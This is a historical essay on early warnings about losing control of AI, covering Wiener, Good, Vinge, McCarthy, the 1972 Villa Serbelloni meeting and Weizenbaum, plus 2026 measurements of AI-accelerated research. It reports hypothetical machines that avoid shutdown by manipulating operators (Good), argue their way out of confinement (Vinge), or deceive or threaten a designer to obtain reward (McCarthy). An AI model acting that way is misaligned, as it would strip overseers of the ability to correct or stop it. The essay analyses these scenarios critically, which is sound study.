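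In March 1981 Samuel returned to the subject in comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani about an older paper of Wiener's on automatic machinery. He found the paper level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" (Samuel, 1981). He considered it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove largely unjustified. Samuel also complained in his drafts that people who shared Wiener's outlook did science and civilization a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

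Samuel thought Wiener had been calm in 1952 because Wiener believed that computers would always be severely limited by their size and simplicity compared with the brain. By 1981 engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a chip a centimeter square, and Samuel conceded in the same comments that the comparison with the brain was no longer so one-sided. He wrote that computers were doing or would soon do many tasks that people had thought only they could do. In one draft he remarked that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. If Wiener had been calm because computers were weak, it is hard to see why more powerful computers should have reassured anyone. Samuel's better evidence was that twenty years had passed without a catastrophe, but we would expect the same if people had not yet handed important and irreversible decisions to machines that learn.

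### What Wiener wanted people to do

*God and Golem, Inc.* contains more practical advice than the article. Wiener opposed limits on research into automata, because "human intelligence is stultified when man sets fixed bounds to his curiosity". But he objected to the motives of "gadget worshipers", engineers and managers who admire machines for being free of human unreliability. He suspected many of them of also wanting a device they could blame for a dangerous decision. He compared this to putting some blank cartridges among the live ones given to a firing squad, so that no soldier has to know that he killed anyone.

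Wiener wanted people to stay involved in the work given to machines. For machine translation, he suggested that the computer offer several versions of a sentence and an expert choose among them, as a teacher corrects a pupil. A diagnostic machine might point out things for a doctor to consider, but he warned that a machine that completed diagnoses by itself would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it drove into a tree.

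Engineers design "failsafe" devices so that a breakdown does no harm. A pump, for example, can be designed to empty itself rather than explode when it fails. Wiener thought such devices were legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognized, so he did not think safety engineering could be enough. He wrote that people had so far been protected from their own folly by their inability to carry it out. As machines became better at achieving human purposes, engineers would have to become better at formulating those purposes.

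That comes close to a case for deliberating about purposes. Wiener wanted the deliberation to continue indefinitely and held that each generation must reassess what science contributes to society. He did not say who should do this or what should happen to the machines in the meantime.

The interviewer from *U.S. News & World Report* asked whether it was too late to halt the drive toward automation. Wiener said that the knowledge was irreversible, like Adam and Eve's after they ate the fruit, but that people could still restrain its use. "More than once, advance has been restrained in the past," he said, and a country that makes a new weapon need not use it immediately. Robert Fano, who directed MIT's largest computing project, was blunter about inevitability, telling the magazine, "You can never stop these things." He compared trying to do so to stopping a river from reaching the sea, and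 recommended dams and waterworks to control the flow. His position was closer to Wiener's than it sounds, because dams also hold water back.

### *Fortune* weighs the fears

Burck's October 1964 article, an example of how the business press responded, divided the public's worries about computers into three fears. The first was mass unemployment. The second was that computers would become so intelligent and creative that they would push most people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". The third was that computers' neat decisions would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral ones.

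Burck saw that the last two conflict. If computers really surpassed people in judgment, broadly understood, letting them decide would not make decisions worse. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, one of his experts, therefore worried about machines that fell short. Neisser said that machines that really thought as people do would be no more frightening than people. But he argued that a computer has no emotions and pursues one aim at a time, which matters a great deal in military and social problems, though not in technical ones. His reason for caution supports Wiener's warning without depending on any forecast of superhuman machines. Other researchers told Burck that such machines were coming.

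David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, made the most specific proposal in the article. According to History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship*, both were at the University of Washington, and their November 1962 paper in *Science* took Wiener's article as its starting point. They worried about highway planners who compute a route from physical factors and overlook how ugly it will be. They thought that a computer's lack of hesitation would make it easy for people to skip value judgments and escape responsibility, and that military systems might react before the officers nominally in charge had time to decide.

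Johnson and Kobler asked people not to let automatic systems make decisions about human affairs without real human involvement "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". They did not ask anyone to stop developing artificial intelligence, which they considered inevitable. Their proposed moratorium on one use of computers is closer to a pause for deciding what AI is for than anything Butler, Turing or Wiener had proposed, though it too leaves open who would decide.

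Burck called their warnings "a one-sided case" that rested on supposition, not experience. He granted that they had a valid point and that "only fools will not be given pause by them", but he argued for going ahead. People had heard the warnings and would probably heed them, he wrote, and experts were already studying the problem of speed. Most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that left its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. He also argued that the computer could no more be shelved than the telescope or the steam engine.

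Competition is a reasonable safeguard for Wiener's bottle factory, because the owner goes bankrupt and a competitor who watches production more closely takes over the market. It doesn't prevent an ugly highway, because the state that builds it has no competitor. It wouldn't help in a nuclear war either, because there would be no second round in which a wiser competitor could benefit. Burck's demand for experience also fails in Wiener's main case, where people could not safely get any. Competition can even discourage caution, if a company or army that waits for human judgment loses to one that doesn't.

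### How the question became one of jobs

Washington took up the first of Burck's three fears. Computers were spreading fast. The historian Sungook Hong reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. People also joked about the threat to human control. Hong quotes a comic poem from 1961 in which scientists fear that the machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners".

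In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about automation, new weapons and the movement for human rights. The 34 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. More than 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum over the following year, according to the magazine Modern Age, which described it as mainly an analysis of automation and unemployment. A writer in The New York Review of Books reduced the committee's case to three claims: automation was a radical break with earlier mechanization, technical change was speeding up, and persistently high unemployment was the proof. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they had work.

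Once the question was about jobs, people could argue about it with numbers. In Commentary's *Automation and the State*, Ben Seligman calculated that with productivity rising 3.6 percent a year and 60 million people in the private labor force, the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year just to keep unemployment from rising, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. A federal budget official quoted in a letter to The New York Review of Books expected many government employees to face "a mad, increasingly competitive scramble" for the remaining jobs. Nobody had comparable figures on whether officers could still follow their machines or whether planners were skipping value judgments.

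Wiener had helped make it easy to hear his argument as a plea for more jobs or more welfare. He had put the factory worker made worthless by machines near the center of his 1949 draft, and in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* he called unemployment from automation a vital difficulty that was no longer conjectural. But his remedy, he told *U.S. News & World Report*, was to stop valuing people by the jobs they do, which is a claim about purpose more than about employment.

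The argument about jobs was also the easiest to refute. Unemployment soon fell below 5 percent for the first time since 1957, and the committee lost its main evidence. This had no bearing on whether people could correct a fast machine in time, but the whole subject became tied to a forecast that seemed to have failed. *Automation Anxiety*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes the middle of the century as the last time the United States seemed to face "job-destroying technologies" on today's scale.

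Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964, and the commission reported in February 1966. It found that automation displaced particular workers, but that overall unemployment depended mainly on demand in the economy. It recommended public jobs for people who could not find other work, and a minimum income for families. Congress had also told the commission to look for human and community needs that new technology could meet, so it discussed health care, transportation and pollution. In a sense, the commission was considering what technology should be for, but it was looking for more things that machines could do. Its instructions did not include the question of which decisions people should keep for themselves, which Johnson and Kobler had wanted people to settle first.

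## What did I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" add to the warning?

Good gave a reason to expect machines to pull far ahead of people quickly. Butler thought people would keep improving machines at whatever pace human inventors could manage. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, pointed out that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so engineers would no longer set the pace once machines could do it better. He still wanted people to build such a machine soon rather than slow down.

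### The idea before 1965

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in 1948 and 1949, while working on a theory of machines that build other machines. He thought a simple machine could build only machines simpler than itself, but a machine above some minimum complexity might build one more complex than itself, which could then do the same. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints a passage in which he said this process "can become explosive". However, he was describing an increase in complexity, which does not always make a machine more intelligent.

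In a 1959 research report for IBM, Good wrote that people could put a capable enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

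In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how engineers might get that far. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. All this assumes that what took evolution longest will also take engineers longest, which is only a guess.

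Good used "explosive" to mean a development far faster than any science had ever seen. He allowed that it might not happen, because machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as retrieving information. One possible cause of a ceiling, he suggested in a note, was that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, as companies and countries can when they grow too large. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

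Good also thought that sooner or later there should be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he added that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He was partly joking, but it is not obvious that the United Nations or anyone else would control machines that can decide to merge.

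### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known version takes only a few lines. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

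By definition, the machine would be better at design than any engineer, but it might still be unable to improve on itself. Good compared it with "any man", but designing a computer takes many people, and a machine that beats each of them separately might not beat them all working together. Good gave part of an answer in 1962, when he noted that machines could link up and act as one, while human committees have to rely on slow speech, but this works only if people can afford enough machines.

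Good also addressed an objection about cost from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price, though he did not explain why twice the price would be enough.

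Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. An intelligence explosion could then still happen, but control would be harder, because the machine would change little by little and its owners would never have a new design to reject.

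People often quote Good's remark about the last invention without its condition, that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. Even MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation just before the condition, though MIRI is a research institute that worries about this danger. The shortened quotation makes Good seem to be announcing the end of human labor, when he is saying that everything depends on a problem he has not solved.

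The condition is also odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could trust the answer only if the machine was already docile. In 1982 he made a similar suggestion about ethics. Philosophers had failed to settle its problems in 2,500 years, so one approach might be to build the machine first and then ask it.

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and might solve social problems, including those it created. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, about £100 million, to build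 it. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would repay the money.

Good admitted, however, that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. If the machine's value could be minus one megakeynes, the same calculation would justify spending just as much to prevent anyone from building it. His figures therefore show that the stakes are high, but they don't justify hurrying to build the machine.

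### How fast and how far?

Suppose that the first redesign in an intelligence explosion takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because a better designer is also a faster one. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four, so an unlimited number of redesigns would fit into four years. The twentieth would take about two minutes, but the time it takes to manufacture a chip or run a test would have broken the pattern long before then.

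Now suppose the first redesign doubles the machine's ability, a gain of 100 percent, and each later percentage gain is half the one before. After four redesigns the machine has 2 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.125, or about 4.2, times its original ability. Its ability levels off at about 4.8 times the original, no matter how many more redesigns follow.

Both patterns could hold for the same machine. It would then redesign itself infinitely many times within four years, but end up less than five times as able as when it began. Faster and faster redesigns are therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

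Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling either. If successive gains are 100, 50, 33, 25 percent and so on, ability reaches 2, 3, 4 and then 5 times its starting level and keeps rising without limit. The outcome depends on the return to research effort, which is how much improvement designers get for a given amount of work. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For an explosion, each improvement has to make the machine a better designer by more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next one. Good's four steps do not establish that this would happen, and nobody can settle it by thinking about the definition of intelligence.

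A limit on self-improvement would not remove the danger. A machine that starts out cleverer than everyone and becomes 4.8 times as able might still be impossible to control, and Wiener's war machine was dangerous without improving itself. The explosion matters mainly because it would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Switching off the power

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and this time he also proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He said he raised the subject mainly because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He did not call for research to stop during that discussion.

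Some people, including Turing in 1951, had suggested being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators. It could suggest paying them well and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites, English workers who smashed machinery, and eventually have them imprisoned or executed.

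The early steps in this story are the most convincing, because each is reasonable advice that a manager might accept without feeling they had given up any control. The story assumes that the machine would try to avoid being switched off, and almost any long task would give it a reason to, since it could not finish the task once it was off. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

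If humans went extinct and machines without consciousness replaced them, Good wrote, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He preferred that to societies in which a few live in luxury and most in misery, because he thought such societies had negative value.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's intelligence explosion but not his hope that the machine would be docile. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool" and that locking it up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes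 of the captors' time.

The captors could ignore all advice, but then they would have no use for the prisoner. An author named Cade had described a national version of this dilemma in 1966. A government that restricts the information its machine receives gets worse decisions from it, while one that gives the machine everything has in effect handed over the country. Cade expected governments to hand over control anyway, for fear that rivals who had already done so would dominate them. This explains, as Turing's forecast and Good's four steps do not, why cleverer machines would end up in charge even if they didn't want power.

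The roboticist Hans Moravec saw the same danger as Butler but drew the opposite lesson. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush toward them. He answered that "we have very little choice" if our culture is to remain viable. Sooner or later, he argued, an unstoppable virus will evolve or a large asteroid will hit the Earth, and a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of coping.

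This argument supports becoming more capable eventually, but it gives little reason to rush. Moravec noted that larger disasters happen less often. If a catastrophic asteroid comes once in millions of years, waiting fifty years to learn how to control the machines adds very little risk. The virus is a more serious worry, because nobody knows when it might appear. Moravec was also defending the survival of a "culture", which might outlast the people who started it if machines carried it on.

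### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In 1965 Good expected people and machines to do the best intellectual work together until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. By 2026 AI companies were designing their models through roughly this kind of collaboration, so researchers could begin to measure whether machines were helping to build better ones.

The evaluation organization METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI research had sped up at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis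 includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to Good's feedback, such as people inventing a better technique without help from the machines it improves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

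To double overall progress, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast. METR (2026) had explained part of the reason in July, in a note on an eightfold rise in the amount of code at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under a standard economic model total output grows to about 2.8 times its earlier level (the square root of eight), because the rest of the work has not become faster.

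Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), applied the same kind of model in reverse. She works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study or see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times to allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate, though people are not always good judges of how much a tool helps them.

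These estimates show diminishing returns, since a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work only doubles the pace of progress. They also show that progress can still accelerate if AI's contribution grows fast enough. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks too.

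Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, but METR's findings suggested to her that the company had already crossed it.

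OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company said that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

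In November OpenAI followed this with a report subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to its main figures, as given in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working alone completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent that does half the tasks does not double the speed of research if people have to wait for the other half. Such gaps could delay an intelligence explosion, though they could also close quickly.

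## Why did AI researchers in the 1970s put the question off, and why did Joseph Weizenbaum object?

In June 1972 ten men met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss how intelligent machines might threaten humanity. They listed serious dangers, then signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The AI researchers among them generally thought it was too early to make policy for machines that nobody knew how to build, and at least one of them had research money to protect. Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, objected that people could already name tasks they should never give a computer, however capable it became.

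### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, a friend of Good's from their time as wartime codebreakers, proposed the meeting. By 1972 he was running the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting and held it at its conference center, Villa Serbelloni. Powell (2023) reconstructed the story from the foundation's archives and Michie's papers in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*.

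Five of the ten men worked at universities and four at Xerox, IBM or Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor" because he took a personal interest in the subject. Michie considered the group varied, but William Olson, the villa's director, wrote that besides "computerologists" it had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

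One psychologist, Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, did attend. Michie insisted that she was there as a "bona fide member", and Olson gave in. But Olson then counted her among the wives, as a "non-conferee", and the written outline of the discussion leaves her out, so nobody can now tell what she contributed.

Another psychologist, Richard Gregory, had supplied the meeting's theme but did not attend. In a 1971 paper he argued that important effects can have causes that nobody notices at the time. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also imagined a machine acting as a judge, and concluded that nobody could measure the social effects because they were moral. If Gregory was right, a meeting of mostly computer scientists was a poor way to study them.

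Michie first called the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but changed the title to "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research" before it met. Powell sees this as a move away from morality and toward consequences, which could include good ones. In April 1971 Michie had planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of their own intellect. The new title may also simply have come from Gregory's paper, "Social implications of intelligent machines". Either way, it made the discussion more comfortable, because researchers could forecast the effects of their work without asking whether they should be doing it at all.

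Cordell Green of Stanford wrote up the dangers. People might lose freedom by letting machines make decisions for them, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", or make a democracy tyrannical by making it better at watching, persuading and coercing its citizens. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence. Green listed about as many benefits, including aids for artists and a richer mental life for ordinary people. The group could not agree whether merging people and intelligent computers into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

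Daniel Bobrow of Xerox proposed government control over large collections of data, to keep them from megalomaniacs. Most of the other proposals were for more research, for instance on programs that could understand other programs. The group largely refused to consider limiting its own work.

In their closing statement, the participants wrote that computer science and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences". They added that machine intelligence would take more time to develop "to any significant degree", and they promised no further work on the subject.

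### McCarthy's letter

John McCarthy, who had organized the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, was openly doubtful about the meeting. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote that he had refused to come because it was too early to speculate, but Powell found him listed among the speakers. A letter McCarthy sent Michie on April 21, 1972, makes Boden's mistake easy to understand. Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he wrote the letter on the letterhead of Stanford's computer science department.

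McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than people "in every way". That might take five years or five hundred, because researchers had probably not yet identified the fundamental problems, and solving them might require another Newton or Einstein. He did not expect robots to live beside people as equals, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer".

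McCarthy was relaxed about controlling intelligent machines because he thought they would not want freedom or power unless someone made the effort to give them humanlike motives. It would be easier, he thought, to have them advise people on how to reach a goal within set limits. He expected that with the machines' help, people would understand the consequences of their policies much better than they did in 1972. He thought the greatest unknown was what would still motivate people who had full knowledge of the universe.

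McCarthy then warned that engineers might build a system that improves itself in ways no human understands, instead of working out what intelligence is and programming it. If they programmed the system to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, it "may find it easier to do this by controlling him" than by pleasing him.

A machine like this would keep doing whatever got the button pressed. It could do good work, but it could also deceive or threaten the designer, which may take less effort for a capable enough machine. It could therefore seek power without wanting it for its own sake, so McCarthy had undercut his own assurance that machines would seek power only if people deliberately gave them humanlike motives. He put the problem off because existing work of this kind was "too primitive to be dangerous".

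He therefore concluded that policy for machines at or above the human level could wait. Once people understood intelligence well enough to produce it, they would know much more about what each policy would lead to, and they could also ask the machine. He expected simpler AI to change society less than home computer terminals and their information services would, which was a good forecast for the next few decades. He ended by warning Michie that "we may just waste each other's time".

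### What 67 computer scientists thought

At the villa, Michie handed out a questionnaire about the future, one copy for the first day and another for the last. According to Powell, Michie later put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs.

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported that about half of those who answered this question called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it waste away. A person can consistently expect a good result and still see a substantial risk of a terrible one.

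The survey does not measure how likely experts thought a takeover was. Michie did not report how many people skipped the question, and if only twenty answered it, "about half" would mean ten. One respondent may have used "substantial" for a 5 percent risk and another for 50 percent. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article contains little about the method and leaves unclear whether he ran the poll himself, though Powell's archival work suggests that he did. The survey does show that the idea of a takeover was respectable among people who built these systems, at a time when almost all of them thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away.

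Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the social impact of machine intelligence was "lacking at present", but he still told the readers of *Nature* that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested auditing computer programs and writing others to teach people how to use intelligent systems. He also said that Samuel's checkers program had helped discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", which Samuel himself had defended against Wiener.

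### Was it too early?

McCarthy was right that researchers would know more if they waited. In 1972 most of them were writing programs that followed explicit rules and logic. The field later largely abandoned this approach for neural networks, which learn from data, so detailed safety rules written at Villa Serbelloni would have been designed for a different kind of machine.

The group's list of dangers has held up much better. Powell points out that courts now use algorithms to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes, that companies and countries compete fiercely over AI, and that researchers struggle to explain what their programs do. Some of these predictions were vague enough to come true in many ways. Still, the participants could ask whether a machine should help sentence people without knowing how a neural network works. People who wait learn far more about how to control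 a machine than about which decisions they want to keep for themselves.

McCarthy's expectation that understanding would come first also depended on researchers taking the route he preferred. Engineers train a neural network without knowing in detail what it will learn, which is closer to the route he thought might be dangerous. So they can produce a capable machine without gaining the knowledge that was supposed to guide policy.

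McCarthy's timetable also left very little time for governments to agree on anything. If a new generation of computers appeared every three years, people would have about three years between the arrival of a machine as intelligent as they were and one far more intelligent. By his estimate, that period might begin in 1977.

Asking the machine which policies to adopt has the same weakness as Good's hope that the machine would explain how to control it. The machine with the reward button would have good reason to recommend policies that suited it. Even an honest machine could only predict the results of each policy, and people would still have to say which results they wanted.

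Waiting also does more harm over time, because more people come to depend on the technology for money and careers. Michie's case shows how early this can start. The Science Research Council, the main source of money for British university science, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. According to McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which requests to support. Lighthill was especially critical of Michie's research, and wanted to move money from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications. He submitted his report in 1972. Michie knew to expect this criticism when he set the final agenda for Villa Serbelloni, so he had good reason to put a benefit beside every danger.

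Powell goes further and calls the participants' claim that it was too early "disingenuous". There is little evidence for this in McCarthy's case, since he worked in California, beyond Lighthill's influence, and took the same position in a private letter as he did in public. The charge is not quite fair to Michie either, since he kept trying to continue the discussion. But funding could have changed what people talked about without making anyone lie, and the field was tiny in 1972. By the time people know enough about a technology, they may no longer be free to refuse it.

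The argument that it was too early would be stronger if its supporters had said what they were waiting for. The Serbelloni group could have agreed to meet again after five years, or once a program passed some test. Because they set no condition, anyone could repeat their conclusion in any later year. They could also have kept discussing the question without halting research.

### Michie tries again

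Michie wanted to continue the discussions and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study by the same group, with outside experts on education and politics, subjects he admitted they had treated only "superficially" at the villa. Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea. Michie then tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants.

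By then Michie was looking outside his field. He invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, and proposed a course at Edinburgh on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence. Powell connects all this with Michie's socialism. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a political activist, and had been science correspondent of the *Daily Worker*. His politics probably explain why he turned to a Labour minister, but they explain less about his proposals, since a conservative could also have wanted audits and a university course.

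### ELIZA's users

The reading Michie chose for Villa Serbelloni included Weizenbaum's 1972 article on computers and society. In it, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay on the subject relied on computer scientists to protect everyone else from harm. He thought a technology's most important effects were often indirect, and that people should look at how computers affected their image of themselves.

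Weizenbaum's example was the microscope. When it was invented, most people thought disease was a punishment from God and treated it with penance and bleeding. The microscope revealed tiny organisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease and changed how people saw their relationship with God. No one would have discovered these effects by listing the practical uses of a lens.

Weizenbaum had watched a computer program affect people in a similar way. In 1966 he published an account of ELIZA, the first chatbot, which played a psychotherapist mostly by rephrasing what the user typed. In a conversation reprinted by The Guardian (2023), a user says her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA replies, "your boyfriend made you come here". *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews teaching slide, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted to talk to ELIZA in private,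 therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and others believed he had solved the problem of making computers understand language.

ELIZA understood nothing, so in each case people had lowered their standard for what counts as understanding or therapy. This weakens the argument for waiting until machines are more powerful before discussing their effects, because a very weak machine had already had this effect.

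### Deciding and choosing

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation, so people can in principle program a computer to do it. Choosing takes judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A parole board, for example, might calculate that a prisoner has a 20 percent chance of committing another crime. Its members still have to choose whether that risk justifies keeping the prisoner locked up, and a more accurate percentage will not answer that question.

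A programmer could make the computer recommend release whenever the risk is below 25 percent, but a person would still have chosen that threshold, perhaps years earlier and without meeting any prisoners. Weizenbaum feared that officials who used such systems would stop feeling responsible for the results, especially once nobody understood the program anymore.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. He was replying to McCarthy, who had read his book as predicting that computers would remain stupid. Weizenbaum argued that people become who they are through human experience, which a computer cannot have, so its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs, however great it became.

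The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes Weizenbaum's best-known rule, that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom while nobody knows how to make computers wise. He never quite decided whether this ban on certain uses was temporary or permanent. By itself, the rule would apply only until somebody built a wise computer, but if a computer's intelligence must always be alien, the ban would never end.

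Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's clearest example of a task that people should refuse to give to machines. He believed that patients of a machine therapist would learn to see themselves as objects, as he said many surgeons come to see everyone, including themselves, after years of cutting and sewing patients. He would therefore object even if the therapist's patients reported feeling better.

Weizenbaum opposed research on speech recognition for different reasons. Its main sponsor, the Defense Department, saw it as a step toward "a fully automated battlefield", and he expected governments to use it to listen in on people. In 1975 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency was intercepting almost all cable and Telex messages leaving the United States and sorting them by computer. Weizenbaum thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet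 recognize speech. His fear was reasonable, but speech recognition also lets deaf people read what others are saying, and stopping the research would prevent that use too.

### Do people need a reason to stop?

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) summarized Weizenbaum as arguing that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language. In Buchanan's summary, Weizenbaum concluded that it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

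Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the moral premise was as simple as Weizenbaum made it seem. We sometimes want officials to treat us anonymously, such as when they count our votes. He also saw that someone could take the argument far enough to prefer the worst human decision maker to the best program. He thought programs were most dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is willing to override them, and programmers can help by making the program show its reasoning. But a manager who has to approve hundreds of recommendations a day may stop reading the explanations.

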